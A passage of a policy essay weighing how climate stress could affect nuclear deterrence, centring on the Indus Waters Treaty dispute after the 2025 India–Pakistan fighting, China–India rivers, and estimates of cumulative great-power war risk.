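At Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota, a flood in 2011 damaged or covered roads and cut off seven missile silos. Some silos also needed months of pumping to remove melted snow. Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri, which houses the stealth bombers, used to have three days a year above 38°C and could have 48 by the end of the century. Hot air is thinner and gives wings less lift, and heat may damage the coating that hides the bombers from radar.

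None of this comes close to removing the American ability to retaliate. Seven silos are under 2 per cent of America's 450, and the three missile fields are unlikely to flood badly together. Kwong also argues in *The Waters Could Claim Nuclear Weapons* that climate change is "very unlikely to undermine" nuclear programmes as a whole, though small accidents could still be devastating. Waltz's test was whether an attacker could be sure that nothing would get through, and no flood could give an attacker that certainty while a single American submarine was at sea.

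Evidence is scarcest for the countries where the danger is probably greatest. Kwong suggests that Pakistan and North Korea need study most urgently, since both have already had disastrous floods and have far fewer weapons and bases to spare. Outsiders know little about how their storage sites would cope. Countries with smaller forces are also more likely to worry about them. If a flood stranded some of Pakistan's missile launchers during a crisis, its generals might fear that India would take advantage, and by Schelling's reasoning they would then have more cause to fire early. Taha Ali, writing for Defence Research and Studies, raises the related worry that a country recovering from a disaster might mistake a rival's routine exercise for an attempt to exploit its weakness. Neither seems to have happened.

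Armed forces can pay to adapt to climate stress. The Department of Defense's *Climate Adaptation Plan 2024–2027* (2024) put the damage and recovery costs of extreme weather to the American military at tens of billions of dollars over a decade, and proposed hardening bases against such weather. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly rejected climate work in March 2025, so it is unclear how much of the plan has survived.

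Melting ice may matter more for strategy than flooded roads do. The United States is not known to send missile submarines on patrol in the Arctic, partly because they would have to break through thick ice to fire. Kwong points out that it might start to if there were less ice, and that missiles launched from there would give Russia less warning. Russia also has too few satellites to watch the region properly. Russian leaders might then have less time and worse information when judging an alarm, which would directly threaten the fourth premise, that war does not start by mistake. Gryazin and Marinova (2026), in *Climate change exacerbates nuclear risks in the Arctic*, warn that the institutions that could manage such changes are fragmented and at a standstill. The deployment is still speculative, since Washington may never choose it and could rule it out by agreement.

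### Allies and new nuclear states

Ali also suggests that a great power busy with its own disasters would be less willing to run nuclear risks for its allies, and that the allies' enemies would notice. This is plausible, but he gives no example. The closest thing to a test was the spring of 2020, when the coronavirus pandemic preoccupied the American government and neither Russia nor China attacked an American ally. This is weak evidence, because it is only one episode and Russia and China were dealing with the pandemic too. American troops stationed in Japan, South Korea and Europe would also still be in an attacker's way during a disaster in the United States.

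Climate policy could increase the number of nuclear-armed states by spreading the ability to enrich uranium. Many governments want nuclear power because it emits little carbon, and some twenty have pledged to triple its capacity, according to the Georgetown Security Studies Review's *It's Getting Hot in Here*. Many designs for small modular reactors need uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 per cent. Weapons need about 90 per cent, but enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes roughly nine-tenths of the work of reaching that level. A country that makes its own fuel for such reactors would therefore be close to being able to build a bomb, a condition called nuclear latency.

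In Saudi Arabia and South Korea, climate change supplies a justification or a means for building nuclear weapons, but the motive comes from a rival. Saudi Arabia has good reasons to want reactors, including power for desalination plants. It also insists on keeping the option to enrich uranium and has said it will get a bomb if Iran does, so its civilian and military purposes can be hard to separate. In South Korea, 71 per cent of the public favours a national nuclear arsenal because of North Korea.

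Nine nuclear-armed states make 36 pairs, and twelve would make 66. If Krepon is right that pairs of states are most likely to fight soon after both show that they have the bomb, each newcomer would bring several dangerous years. Waltz, by contrast, would have expected the newcomers to become more careful. Neither Saudi Arabia nor South Korea is a great power, so the main concern for great-power war is whether a crisis over a new arsenal would draw in the United States and China. The Georgetown article acknowledges that the effect of exporting small reactors is still uncertain.

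### Why deterrence might hold, or even improve

Most climate damage arrives slowly enough for governments to build reservoirs, change crops and negotiate. Norway, a NATO member, and Russia, which has thousands of nuclear weapons, disputed a large area of the Barents Sea for about forty years. The waters were rich in fish and possibly in oil and gas, but in 2010, as the Arctic ice was retreating, the two countries agreed to split the area roughly in half. Strong institutions can reduce the risk of climate-related conflict, according to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Climate and Conflict* (2025). The great powers have stronger institutions than most states. But slow change also gives a state that expects to be weaker in twenty years a reason to press its claim now, and a gradual trend can still produce a sudden disaster, such as a summer of extreme heat or drought.

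Disasters that hit both sides at once may also calm a dispute. Devlin and Hendrix found this effect in years when neighbouring countries were both short of rain. Soldiers rescuing people from a flood cannot guard a border. Hamilton accepts that disasters will turn China's attention inward, but doubts that this makes war less likely, because Chinese leaders may grow more anxious about supplies from abroad.

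That anxiety matters because buying what is missing is usually the cheapest answer to a shortage. Suppose a great power loses 10 billion cubic metres of irrigation water a year, a large amount. A tonne of wheat takes roughly 1,000 cubic metres to grow, so that water would have produced about 10 million tonnes, worth some $2.5 billion at $250 a tonne. SIPRI estimates that Russia's military spending was around $149 billion in 2024, the third year of its war in Ukraine. A government that fought a war on that scale to get the water back would spend about sixty times what the replacement wheat would cost. Cities can pay more for water than farms can, and desalinating seawater on the coast costs roughly $0.50 a cubic metre.

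This argument has two limits. The money does not automatically reach the farmers who lost their fields, and in India, Australian wheat cannot replace their livelihoods. More seriously, a country can buy food only if someone will sell it and ships can deliver it. Trade is least reliable in a confrontation between great powers, when governments turn first to sanctions and blockades. In Copeland's account, Japan went to war in 1941 because it could no longer buy what it needed. So for China, open trade routes probably do more than its nuclear weapons to make a war over resources pointless.

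Some writers hope that the shared danger will bring nuclear rivals together. Brill wants them to negotiate arms reductions and spend the savings on adapting to a warmer world. Shawn Rostker, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, sees climate change as a neutral subject on which governments could cooperate, making room for talks about weapons. This has not happened yet, and the hope is as speculative as Hamilton's fear of a desperate China.

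A country's desperation also affects its neighbour's decisions. A country that would collapse without a river has more reason to run risks for it, which makes its threat to fight for the river easier to believe. In Powell's crisis model, if an upstream country values the river at 100 and the river's value to an increasingly dependent downstream country rises to 1,000, the greatest risk the downstream country would run rises from 1 per cent to 9 per cent, while the upstream country's stays at about 1 per cent. If the upstream government could tell how much its neighbour depended on the river, it would be slower to cut off the water, and deterrence would protect the downstream country better than before.

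## Rivers shared by India, Pakistan and China

Pakistan is the real country most like the downstream one in the river example. It waters most of its crops from rivers that reach it through territory India holds, and it disputes India's claim to some of that territory. Both countries have nuclear weapons. China is upstream of both, since the Indus and the Brahmaputra rise in Tibet.

### The two basins

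The Indus flows from Tibet through Ladakh and Pakistani-held Kashmir and then down the length of Pakistan to the sea. Five large rivers join it from the east: the Jhelum, Chenab, Ravi, Beas and Sutlej. The plains below are so dry that most farming there depends on canals. The Brahmaputra runs east across Tibet, turns south through a deep gorge and enters India in Arunachal Pradesh, a state that China claims. It then crosses Assam into Bangladesh.

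Warming threatens the Indus more than the Brahmaputra, because more of the Indus's water comes from ice and snow. The hydrologist Arthur Lutz and colleagues estimated in 2014 that melting glaciers supply about 41 per cent of the flow in the upper Indus basin and melting snow another 22 per cent. In the upper Brahmaputra basin they supply about a quarter together, and most of the rest is rain.

Melting glaciers first increase a river's flow and later reduce it. The water a glacier releases in a summer is roughly its area times the depth of ice that melts. If warming raises that depth by half while the glacier shrinks to 80 per cent of its old area, it releases 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as much water as before. At 40 per cent, it releases 0.6 times as much. Most projections have meltwater in the Indus peaking around the middle of this century.

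Pakistan's yearly water supply may not fall much over the next few decades, but it will probably become less reliable as snow melts earlier in the spring and monsoon rain falls in heavier bursts. So far, population growth has reduced the water available to each person far more than warming has, since Pakistan has about seven times as many people as in 1951.

### What the treaty allocates

India and Pakistan signed the Indus Waters Treaty in 1960 after nine years of talks led by the World Bank. It divides the rivers between them instead of sharing the water of each one. India received the three eastern rivers, the Ravi, Beas and Sutlej, which carry about 33 million acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres). Pakistan received the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab, which carry about 135 million, or four-fifths of the total. The treaty secures the water supply for 80 per cent of Pakistan's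 farms, according to The Straits Times' *India must uphold water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, international court says* (2026).

Under the Indus Waters Treaty, India may still use the western rivers for some irrigation and for run-of-the-river power plants, which run on the river's flow and store little water. It may also build up to 3.6 million acre-feet of storage on them. A joint commission exchanges data and inspects projects. Technical differences go to a neutral expert and larger disputes to a court of arbitration. The treaty has no exit clause and remains in force until both countries ratify an agreement to end it.

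The Indus Waters Treaty guarantees Pakistan no fixed volume of water. If the Chenab shrinks, Pakistan bears nearly all of the loss. This removes one source of dispute, because the two countries don't have to agree on how to divide a shortage. But Pakistan has no claim on India's water in a dry year, and neither country has a claim on water from China, which never signed the treaty.

### How far India can cut the flow

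India cannot stop the western rivers. Global Rift's *India Froze the Indus Treaty. Now the Water Itself Is the Weapon* (2026), an unsigned newsletter, reports broad agreement among analysts that India can for now affect the timing of the flow far more than its volume. The rivers' combined flow, about 0.37 million acre-feet on an average day, supports this.

| Storage or diversion | Million acre-feet | Share of a year's flow | Average flow it equals |
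|---|---|---|---|
| Working storage allowed at India's Baglihar dam | 0.026 | 0.02% | Under 2 hours |
| Planned tunnel from the Chenab to the Beas, per year | 1.9 | 1.4% | 5 days |
| All the storage the treaty allows India | 3.6 | 2.7% | 10 days |
| A reservoir the size of China's Three Gorges | 32 | 24% | 86 days |

India would need more than four reservoirs the size of Three Gorges to hold back a year's flow, and the steep valleys have no room for reservoirs that large. Vatsa (2026) concluded in *India-Pakistan Water Row* that large-scale storage or diversion remains years away.

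Averages obscure Pakistan's vulnerability between October and March, when farmers sow and water their wheat but only about a fifth of the flow arrives. If India built all the storage the treaty allows and filled it in those months, it could withhold about 13 per cent of the winter supply. A single dam can also do harm for a few days. When the Chenab is low, at perhaps 200 cubic metres a second, filling the Baglihar dam's working storage takes about two days. Refilling the reservoir after emptying it completely takes much longer, so the treaty allows this only in the high-water weeks between late June and the end of August.

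Global Rift relays reports that India has flushed silt from the Baglihar and Salal dams outside that season and without notice, and that it briefly held back the Chenab. Pakistan's own water authority denied social-media claims that the flushing had caused floods. Pakistan loses more from the end of regular data on river levels. India did pass on some flood warnings through its diplomats in August 2025, calling them humanitarian.

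### From Pahalgam to the ceasefire

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in a meadow at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India identified two of the three attackers as Pakistani and accused Pakistan of backing them, which Pakistan denied. On 23 April India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" gave up support for cross-border terrorism (Business Standard, *The river in between*, 2026). It also closed the main land crossing and expelled Pakistani military attachés.

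On 24 April Pakistan's leaders said they would treat any attempt to stop or divert their water as an act of war and would respond with every kind of national power. Many people took that as a reference to nuclear weapons.

On 7 May India attacked nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir with missiles and other precision weapons. It called the sites militant bases and said it had not targeted any Pakistani military facilities. Pakistan reported civilian deaths and shot down several Indian aircraft. India later acknowledged losing aircraft but did not say how many. For two days the armies exchanged artillery fire and sent drones against each other's air defences. Early on 10 May India struck Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan, and Pakistan struck Indian bases in return.

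The fighting stopped that afternoon. President Trump announced the ceasefire and claimed credit for it, while India says senior officers from the two armies arranged it by telephone. Both sides agreed to stop firing on land, at sea and in the air. The agreement did not mention water. The two governments together acknowledged fewer than a hundred deaths of their own, though India claimed to have killed more than a hundred militants.

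### The treaty since the ceasefire

Pakistan has challenged India in court while India has continued building. In June 2025 the court of arbitration in The Hague held that India could not suspend the treaty on its own. In August 2025 it ruled, in a case Pakistan had started in 2016, that India has a general duty to "let flow" the western rivers, according to Dawn's *Govt hails Hague court’s award saying India must ‘let flow’ waters*. A further award on 15 May 2026 addressed how much water Indian power plants may store.

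In the strongest ruling, on 31 August 2026, the court held that the treaty remains fully in force and that India had no justification for suspending it. The court also barred India from pouring concrete above specified levels at Ratle, an 850-megawatt plant on the Chenab (Ahmed and Saaliq, 2026, *Hague arbitration panel says India must honor water-sharing treaty with Pakistan*). That limit lasts until 90 days after a neutral expert decides whether the plant's design complies with the treaty, a decision expected by July 2027.

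India rejects all of this. It argues that the World Bank should not have started the neutral expert and court proceedings on the same questions at the same time in 2022, and that the court therefore does not legally exist. The Bank had conceded that running both posed practical and legal difficulties. No one can enforce the award against India. A government with a losing legal case would probably take the same position.

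On 18 November 2026 India and Pakistan clashed over the Indus Waters Treaty at the UN Security Council. Pakistan's delegate accused India of holding 240 million people hostage (Geo News, *Pakistan tells UN India cannot hold its 240m people hostage*, 2026), and India's ambassador accused Pakistan of misusing the debate for propaganda. Two days later India's foreign ministry repeated that there was "absolutely no change" in its position (The Hitavada, *With Pak minister at SCO, India says its IWT position unchanged*, 2026). But India had invited Pakistan's climate minister, Musadik Malik, to a regional forum in Delhi. On 22 November Malik offered to discuss the treaty if India invited Pakistan to talks (The New Indian Express, *Pak minister seeks India's invitation for talks on Indus Waters Treaty*, 2026).

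### Was this nearly a climate war?

The crisis does not appear to have been a climate war, although India suspended a water treaty two weeks before the fighting. A conflict is climate-driven only if it would have been less likely or less severe without climate change. The gunmen at Pahalgam did not attack over water. India said it aimed to punish militants and the state it held responsible, and its missiles hit buildings that it linked to them. Pakistan fired back because India had bombed it.

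The ceasefire is even better evidence, because Pakistan's leaders would hardly have accepted one that left the treaty suspended if they had been fighting for the country's rivers. Pakistan accused India of shelling the intake of its Neelum–Jhelum power plant, the only reported attack on a water installation, but India called the charge a fabrication.

Climate policy may have made India's suspension of the Indus Waters Treaty a little more likely. India had asked to renegotiate the treaty in 2023 and again in 2024, citing population growth and its need for clean energy as well as terrorism, and it repeated those reasons in its letter to Pakistan on 24 April 2025. Even before the Pahalgam attack, climate policy gave India another reason to escape the treaty's limits, because hydropower on the western rivers would help it use less coal. The suspension did not cause the air strikes, however.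 India had carried out smaller attacks after militant violence in 2016 and 2019, when the treaty was intact.

"Climate war" is the wrong name for the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan. A later war could deserve it, because the crisis disabled the Indus Waters Treaty, which had kept water out of the two countries' other disputes. The treaty had survived three wars, and Tir and Stinnett found that features it contains, such as data sharing, inspections and dispute procedures, make water shortages less dangerous.

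Dam construction also gives Pakistan a deadline for an attack. Pakistan could bomb an empty dam without drowning anyone downstream, but bombing a full one would flood its own Punjab. If its leaders came to believe that India was building enough storage to ruin the wheat crop, they would have to act before the reservoir filled. Indian newspapers reported that Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, told a private dinner in Florida in August 2025 that Pakistan would wait for India to build a dam and then destroy it with missiles. India would have trouble reassuring him even if it wanted to, because it has just suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, the most successful agreement the two countries have made. This makes the dispute a severe case of Fearon's problem of trust.

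None of the projects now under way would do that much damage. The planned tunnel would take perhaps 7 per cent of the Chenab's water, and the Ratle plant would return the water it uses to the river.

### What deterrence prevented

Nuclear weapons did not prevent the attack at Pahalgam, India's suspension of the Indus Waters Treaty, India's missile strikes or Pakistan's retaliation. India's military responses to militant attacks have also become larger while Pakistan's arsenal has grown.

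| Attack in India | People killed | India's military response |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, Delhi, 2001 | 9 | Massed troops on the border for ten months, but did not attack |
| Mumbai, 2008 | 166 | None |
| Uri army base, 2016 | 19 | Ground raids just across the line dividing Kashmir |
| Pulwama, 2019 | 40 | An air strike inside Pakistan itself |
| Pahalgam, 2025 | 26 | Strikes on nine sites, then on air bases across Pakistan |

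The size of India's response has not matched the number of people killed. Better weapons explain part of the change, since India could not have hit nine buildings precisely from its own airspace in 2001. Governments and Indian voters' expectations have also changed. Leaders have probably learned from each round too. In 2016 India found that it could cross the Line of Control without a nuclear reply, and in 2019 that it could bomb Pakistan proper. But, as on Schelling's slope, taking one step safely is little evidence that the next will be safe.

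In 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days, but neither army tried to take territory and neither side used a nuclear weapon. India spends more than eight times as much on its armed forces as Pakistan does, so fear of Pakistan's nuclear weapons is a natural explanation for India's restraint on the ground. That restraint could also be explained by India's aim, which was to punish Pakistan and did not require taking land, or by pressure from American officials, who at first kept their distance but by 10 May were urging both governments to stop. That day Pakistan let it be known that its prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons, but its defence minister then denied that a meeting had been arranged. If this was a nuclear signal, it was probably meant for American leaders as much as for Indian ones, and it may have worked.

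The two governments drew opposite conclusions. Pakistan's leaders believe they stopped a much stronger enemy. Two days after the ceasefire, Prime Minister Modi declared that India would no longer tolerate nuclear blackmail and had only paused its operations. If both are sincere, each will expect the other to hold back at the same point in the next conflict.

### Two nuclear postures

Pakistan reserves the right to use nuclear weapons first because it expects to lose a long conventional war. It has never announced exactly when it would do so. In 2002 Khalid Kidwai, the general who ran its nuclear planning staff, told two visiting Italian physicists that Pakistan might use them if India conquered a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its army or air force, strangled it economically, or pushed it into political collapse. The physicists' examples of economic strangling included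 a naval blockade and stopping the waters of the Indus.

A water cutoff is therefore one of the few climate-related events that a nuclear-armed state has linked, at least informally, to nuclear use. The threat is hard to apply because water losses, unlike an armoured invasion, can be gradual. A loss of 1 per cent of the flow this decade and 3 per cent in the next never crosses an obvious line. India could take water slowly, much as a state can seize small strips of border, without giving Pakistan an occasion to carry out its threat. Pakistan's leaders gain from leaving the line vague because India has to guess where it is, but India may guess wrong.

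In 2011 Pakistan tested the Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 kilometres that can carry a small nuclear warhead. It is meant to stop Indian tanks, which the Indian army had planned to send across the border before outsiders could intervene. Because the missile's range is so short, its launchers must move close to the fighting, where Indian forces could overrun them and officers would have little time to ask for orders. In August 2025 Pakistan announced a separate rocket force for conventional missiles. That could give its leaders a non-nuclear option to try before using the Nasr, although India would have to work out whether an incoming missile was conventional or nuclear.

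India officially promises not to use nuclear weapons first, except in response to chemical or biological attacks, and threatens massive retaliation against any nuclear use. The threat is weak against a weapon like the Nasr. If Pakistan destroyed an Indian tank column on Pakistani soil with one small warhead, Indian leaders would have to choose between destroying Pakistani cities, at the risk of losing their own, and failing to carry out their threat.

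India's nuclear forces are becoming more flexible than its doctrine. India now stores some missiles in sealed canisters, so it can keep warheads fitted and fire at short notice. It has also tested a missile that carries several warheads, and it has missile submarines at sea. The political scientists Christopher Clary and Vipin Narang argued in 2019 that India was acquiring the means to strike Pakistan's nuclear weapons first, and that some Indian officials had become interested in doing so. That August, after their article appeared, India's defence minister said the future of the no-first-use promise depended on circumstances.

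Much of this makes sense as protection against China, which has about three times as many warheads as India, but Pakistan cannot assume that it is aimed only at China. By Schelling's reasoning, a country with a vulnerable arsenal has reason to fire early, and Pakistan has more reason each year to think its weapons are becoming easier to find. The accurate conventional missiles that India used against air bases in 2025 add to this concern, because India could attack nuclear launchers with them without breaking its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

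Small warheads may also weaken the reluctance to use any nuclear weapon at all. *Testing the Firebreak* (2026) examines this with a survey experiment in India and Pakistan, starting from the theory that low-yield weapons affect people's commitment to not using nuclear weapons. The firebreak is the conceptual barrier between conventional and nuclear war. Surveys are a good way to find out whether the public sees a small nuclear strike as a different kind of act from a large one, but they are a poorer guide to what a handful of generals, who would probably make the decision in Pakistan, would do after losing an armoured division.

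### China and India

On the night of 15 June 2020, Chinese and Indian soldiers fought in the Galwan valley, high in the western Himalayas. They used clubs, stones and iron bars, because a 1996 agreement bans firearms and explosives near the line that separates the two armies. Twenty Indian soldiers died, some after falling into the freezing river. Eight months later, China acknowledged that four of its soldiers had died. These were the first deaths in fighting on that border since 1975.

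The Galwan eventually drains into the Indus, but the clash there was over territory, not water. The two governments disagreed about where the line between their forces runs, India had been building a road nearby, and Chinese troops had moved forward into areas that both sides patrolled. Each side sent tens of thousands of extra troops. In October 2024 they agreed on patrols at the last two contested places, and Modi visited China in August 2025.

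Nuclear deterrence can explain only a little of this restraint. China and India have both promised never to use nuclear weapons first. If each believes the other, neither has much reason to fear that a brawl on a ridge will end in a nuclear strike. The stability-instability paradox would then predict more fighting than has occurred. The ban on firearms probably did more to keep the deaths to a couple of dozen. It has since weakened, because India allowed its commanders to use guns in exceptional cases, and soldiers fired warning shots in September 2020.

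India and China have a separate dispute over water. In July 2025 China began building a 60-gigawatt hydropower project on the Brahmaputra, at the bend where the river drops towards India. The project would send water through tunnels in the mountain and return it to the river below. The chief minister of Arunachal Pradesh called it a "water bomb". India wants to build a large dam downstream, partly to absorb any sudden release, and villagers who would lose their land are resisting it.

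China could not dry up the Brahmaputra, because most of the rain that feeds it falls south of the mountains and hydroelectric plants return the water they use to the river. Estimates of how much of its water comes from Chinese territory run from under a tenth to about a third. Floods are a more serious danger. In 2000 a landslide blocked a tributary in Tibet, and when the blockage burst, the water destroyed bridges and killed people in Arunachal Pradesh. A dam in an earthquake zone could fail in a similar way, and Indian officials might not know at first whether it was an accident or an attack. The two countries have no treaty on sharing water, only arrangements for exchanging flood data, which have lapsed. In 2017, during a border standoff, China stopped sending India the data while still supplying Bangladesh.

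Most specialists on these rivers therefore expect years of accusations, competing dams and withheld data, but few expect a war. China has no need to fight, since it already holds the upper river, and India would gain nothing by attacking a dam whose collapse would flood Assam. War would also disrupt trade between them, which came to about $128 billion in the year to March 2025. Fleishman and Shidore saw climate change as a possible catalyst for escalation on this border, but they were thinking more of the disputed land than of the water. Their concern is reasonable, because soldiers are now stationed in places that both armies used to leave empty in winter, and melting ice and permafrost make roads and posts there less stable.

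India is upstream of Pakistan and downstream of China, so suspending the Indus Waters Treaty has weakened its case against China. It cannot easily demand that China share data and respect downstream needs while refusing to do the same for Pakistan.

China's support for Pakistan could more plausibly lead to a great-power war than a dispute over the Brahmaputra could. Pakistan flew Chinese-made fighters against India in May 2025, and India's deputy army chief later accused China of passing Pakistan live information about Indian deployments. China kept its own forces out of that conflict. If Pakistan were losing a future war over the Chenab, China would have to choose between letting its ally lose and putting pressure on India along the Himalayan border.

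### The British assessment of the Himalayas

In the UK government assessment of January 2026, officials judged with medium confidence that Himalayan ecosystems have a 40 to 50 per cent chance of starting to collapse from 2030. They had only low confidence in their dates for the Amazon, the Congo basin and the northern forests. They also thought the Himalayas would be harder to restore than tropical forests.

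They define ecosystem collapse as passing a threshold beyond which an ecosystem may never recover its structure and functions. Warming, land use and pollution can all cause it. Passing the threshold does not mean that rivers have run dry, and the change could take decades or centuries. They chose the regions based on a review of published studies and workshops with 81 biodiversity experts. The experts voted on which features of an ecosystem would matter most to Britain, but were not asked how likely India, Pakistan or China was to fight.

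The officials had moderate confidence in their estimates of the harm to people but lower confidence in their judgements about security, because they considered the politics of 2030 and 2050 highly uncertain. They were also describing a reasonable worst case. That is a sound basis for government planning, but it means that even the odds of 40 to 50 per cent are not a neutral best guess. The 2030 date is a worst-case judgement about ecology, and a commentator who quotes it as a forecast of war over Himalayan rivers is adding a prediction about governments that the officials did not make.

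## How large the risk is, and over how long

The Himalayan glaciers will go on shrinking for the rest of this century, so fear of retaliation would have to restrain several generations of leaders. Even a small yearly risk adds up over that time. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* compares this to air travel, where a passenger with a 1 per cent chance of a long delay on any one flight will more likely than not have at least one such delay over a hundred flights.

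Suppose the chance of a great-power war is p in every year, whatever happened the year before. The chance of getting through one year without war is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one war in n years is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The table gives the total risk over the roughly 75 years left in this century, first without climate stress and then with climate stress that raises each year's risk by a tenth.

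| Yearly risk | Total over 75 years | Total if each yearly risk is a tenth higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 53% | 56% |
| 0.1% | 7% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 0.7% | 0.8% |

These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured the yearly risk of a great-power war or how much climate stress would raise it. The yearly risk before climate stress matters much more than the extra tenth that climate stress adds. Raising that yearly risk from 0.1 to 1 per cent increases the total by 46 percentage points, while the extra tenth adds 3.5 points at the higher rate and less than one at the lower. Climate stress of this kind therefore adds the most risk where deterrence was already unreliable.

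### Why the yearly risk is not constant

The risk of war in a rivalry changes from year to year. A risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to about 7 per cent over 75 years. If one of those years instead carries the one-in-three risk that President Kennedy gave for the Cuban missile crisis, the total is 38 per cent. Most of the danger in a long peace may come from a few weeks of crisis. So it matters more whether climate change would cause such crises, or make them harder to end, than whether it slightly raises the risk in quiet years.

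Events in one year also change the risk in later years. The direct line between Washington and Moscow probably made the years after 1963 safer. India and Pakistan came out of their 2025 conflict without a working water treaty, and each believes the other will back down next time, which probably makes their next crisis more dangerous. The formula leaves out both effects because it treats the years as independent.

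A steady fall in the risk makes the biggest difference. If the risk starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every 25 years, the total risk is 27 per cent over 75 years and only about 31 per cent over all future years, because the later years add so little.

### Who pays if deterrence fails

Matthew Rendall, a political scientist at the University of Nottingham, argues that deterrence cannot last indefinitely, because an event with some chance of happening each year will almost certainly happen eventually. He accepts that skill has helped to keep the peace, much as pilots and engineers keep aeroplanes in the air, but an airline that flies for long enough will still lose a plane. In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (2022), he puts the yearly risk of nuclear war nearer to one in a hundred than one in a million.

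He also argues that deterrence is a "front-loaded good". People alive now benefit from higher status for their country and, many believe, a lower risk of conventional war. Much of the expected harm falls on people born later, because a large nuclear war might damage the living world for a very long time.

Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose that without nuclear weapons the yearly risk of great-power war is 1.5 per cent, and that a war does 50 units of harm to the people then alive. With nuclear weapons the risk falls to 0.3 per cent, but a war does 150 units of harm to the people then alive and 1,000 to those born later. Over a generation of 30 years, the figures are:

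| | Chance of war | Expected harm to the living | Expected harm to later people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without nuclear weapons | 36% | 18 | 0 |
| With nuclear weapons | 9% | 13 | 86 |

People alive now do better with nuclear weapons, although the total expected harm, including harm to later people, is more than five times higher. Each generation could keep the weapons for the same reason until a nuclear war happened. But if such a war did less than about 60 units of harm to later people, keeping the weapons would be better for present and later people taken together.

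Several people have resisted this line of argument, including Waltz, who made fun of the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow for saying in 1960 that it was a "statistical fact" that somebody would use nuclear weapons within ten years. In *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation*, Rendall (2007) replied that a few decades of peace are too short to tell whether the risk over the past half-century was 40 per cent or 15 per cent. He is right, but the record is therefore also too short to support his own estimate of about 1 per cent a year during the Cold War, a rate at which the cumulative risk passes 50 per cent after 69 years.

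Joseph Nye, another political scientist, compared deterrence to Russian roulette and noted that a pistol with a hundred chambers is much safer than one with six. Rendall answered that this helps only someone who plays a few times. Rendall would be right over thousands of years, but the question for climate change is the next 75 or 100 years, and over that period the size of the annual risk matters a great deal. A 1 per cent annual risk of war adds up to about even odds, while a 0.01 per cent annual risk adds up to under 1 per cent. Rendall's conclusion that war is inevitable in the long run is therefore little guide to whether deterrence will survive this century.

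Rendall adds the condition that the risk does not steadily fall, but it could. Western European states fought each other for centuries and no longer plan for war among themselves. Rendall wants researchers to find out how such a peace could spread, and he hopes a wider peace would allow time for nuclear weapons to become obsolete. But climate stress would make a steady fall in risk harder to achieve between states that share rivers.

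Realists, who think that states compete for security because no world government protects them, object that no better arrangement is available. Rendall partly agrees. Disarmed states could not reliably promise not to rearm during a conflict, and he concedes that a failed attempt at disarmament could make a catastrophic war more likely. In 2007 he therefore proposed that Russia and the United States cut their arsenals to around 200 warheads each, so that a war would do less damage to people who had no say in it. By Waltz's own reasoning, such small arsenals would deter just as well.

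### Estimates of war and nuclear war

Stephen Clare, who wrote the Founders Pledge study, estimated a chance of about one in three that a war at least as large as the Second World War will break out in the next 100 years. That equals a steady yearly risk of about 0.4 per cent. He combined three models and weighted each by how much he trusted it. One continues the modern average of roughly two major wars a century. Another assumes that a war of some size starts about every two years and draws its death toll from a distribution with a very long tail, like the one Clauset studied. The third assumes that the risk fell after 1945.

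The weights matter because the models disagree so much. Suppose someone is equally unsure whether the yearly risk of a great-power war is still 2 per cent or has fallen to 0.4. The chance of the 73 years without such a war since 1953 is 23 per cent at the first rate and 75 per cent at the second. After taking this into account, she should give the higher rate a probability of 23 per cent and the lower one 77. The chance of a great-power war in the next 75 years is then

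0.23 × 78% + 0.77 × 26% = 38%.

If she had started 80 per cent sure that nothing had changed, she would get 55 per cent, and if she had started only 20 per cent sure, she would get 30 per cent. Even a believer in the long peace ends up with a substantial risk, because 0.4 per cent a year adds up over 75 years.

Other estimates come from forecasts. John Halstead's *Climate Change Longtermism* (2023), a report on the website of William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, includes the odds that users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave in August 2022 for wars between particular countries. For nuclear war, the best source is a survey by Williams, Karger and colleagues, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024). They asked 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least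 10 million people by 2045. The specialists' median answer was 5 per cent, according to Harvard's Belfer Center, and the superforecasters' was 1 per cent.

| Event | Who gave the estimate | Chance | Equivalent yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| War on the scale of the Second World War or larger, within 100 years | Clare | 33% | 0.4% |
| US–China war before 2035 | Metaculus users | 16% | 1.4% |
| India–China war before 2035 | Metaculus users | 20% | 1.8% |
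| US–Russia war before 2050 | Metaculus users | 25% | 1.0% |
| Thermonuclear war by 2070 | Metaculus users | 8% | 0.2% |
| Nuclear war killing at least 10 million by 2045 | Specialists | 5% | 0.2% |
| Nuclear war killing at least 10 million by 2045 | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.05% |

These figures cover wars from any cause, so none isolates the risk from climate change. They also cover very different events. Metaculus users thought a war between two particular great powers was several times more likely in a given year than a thermonuclear war anywhere, so they apparently expected most such wars to stay conventional or to be small. Halstead warns that the site may count some events as wars that most people would not. The users also gave a 61 per cent chance that a conflict between India and Pakistan would kill at least 100 people by 2050. The fighting of May 2025 may already have met that threshold,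 depending on whose death toll one accepts.

The specialists' estimate was five times the superforecasters'. If their rates held for 75 years, the total risk would be about 17 per cent by the specialists' estimate and 3.5 per cent by the superforecasters'. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within a year or two, and nobody has a track record on nuclear war. Specialists know more about the weapons, but their estimates may be too high because people who worry about nuclear war are probably more likely to make a career of studying it. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment pilot study, compared the two kinds of forecaster partly because the size of their disagreement gives some idea of how uncertain the forecasts are.

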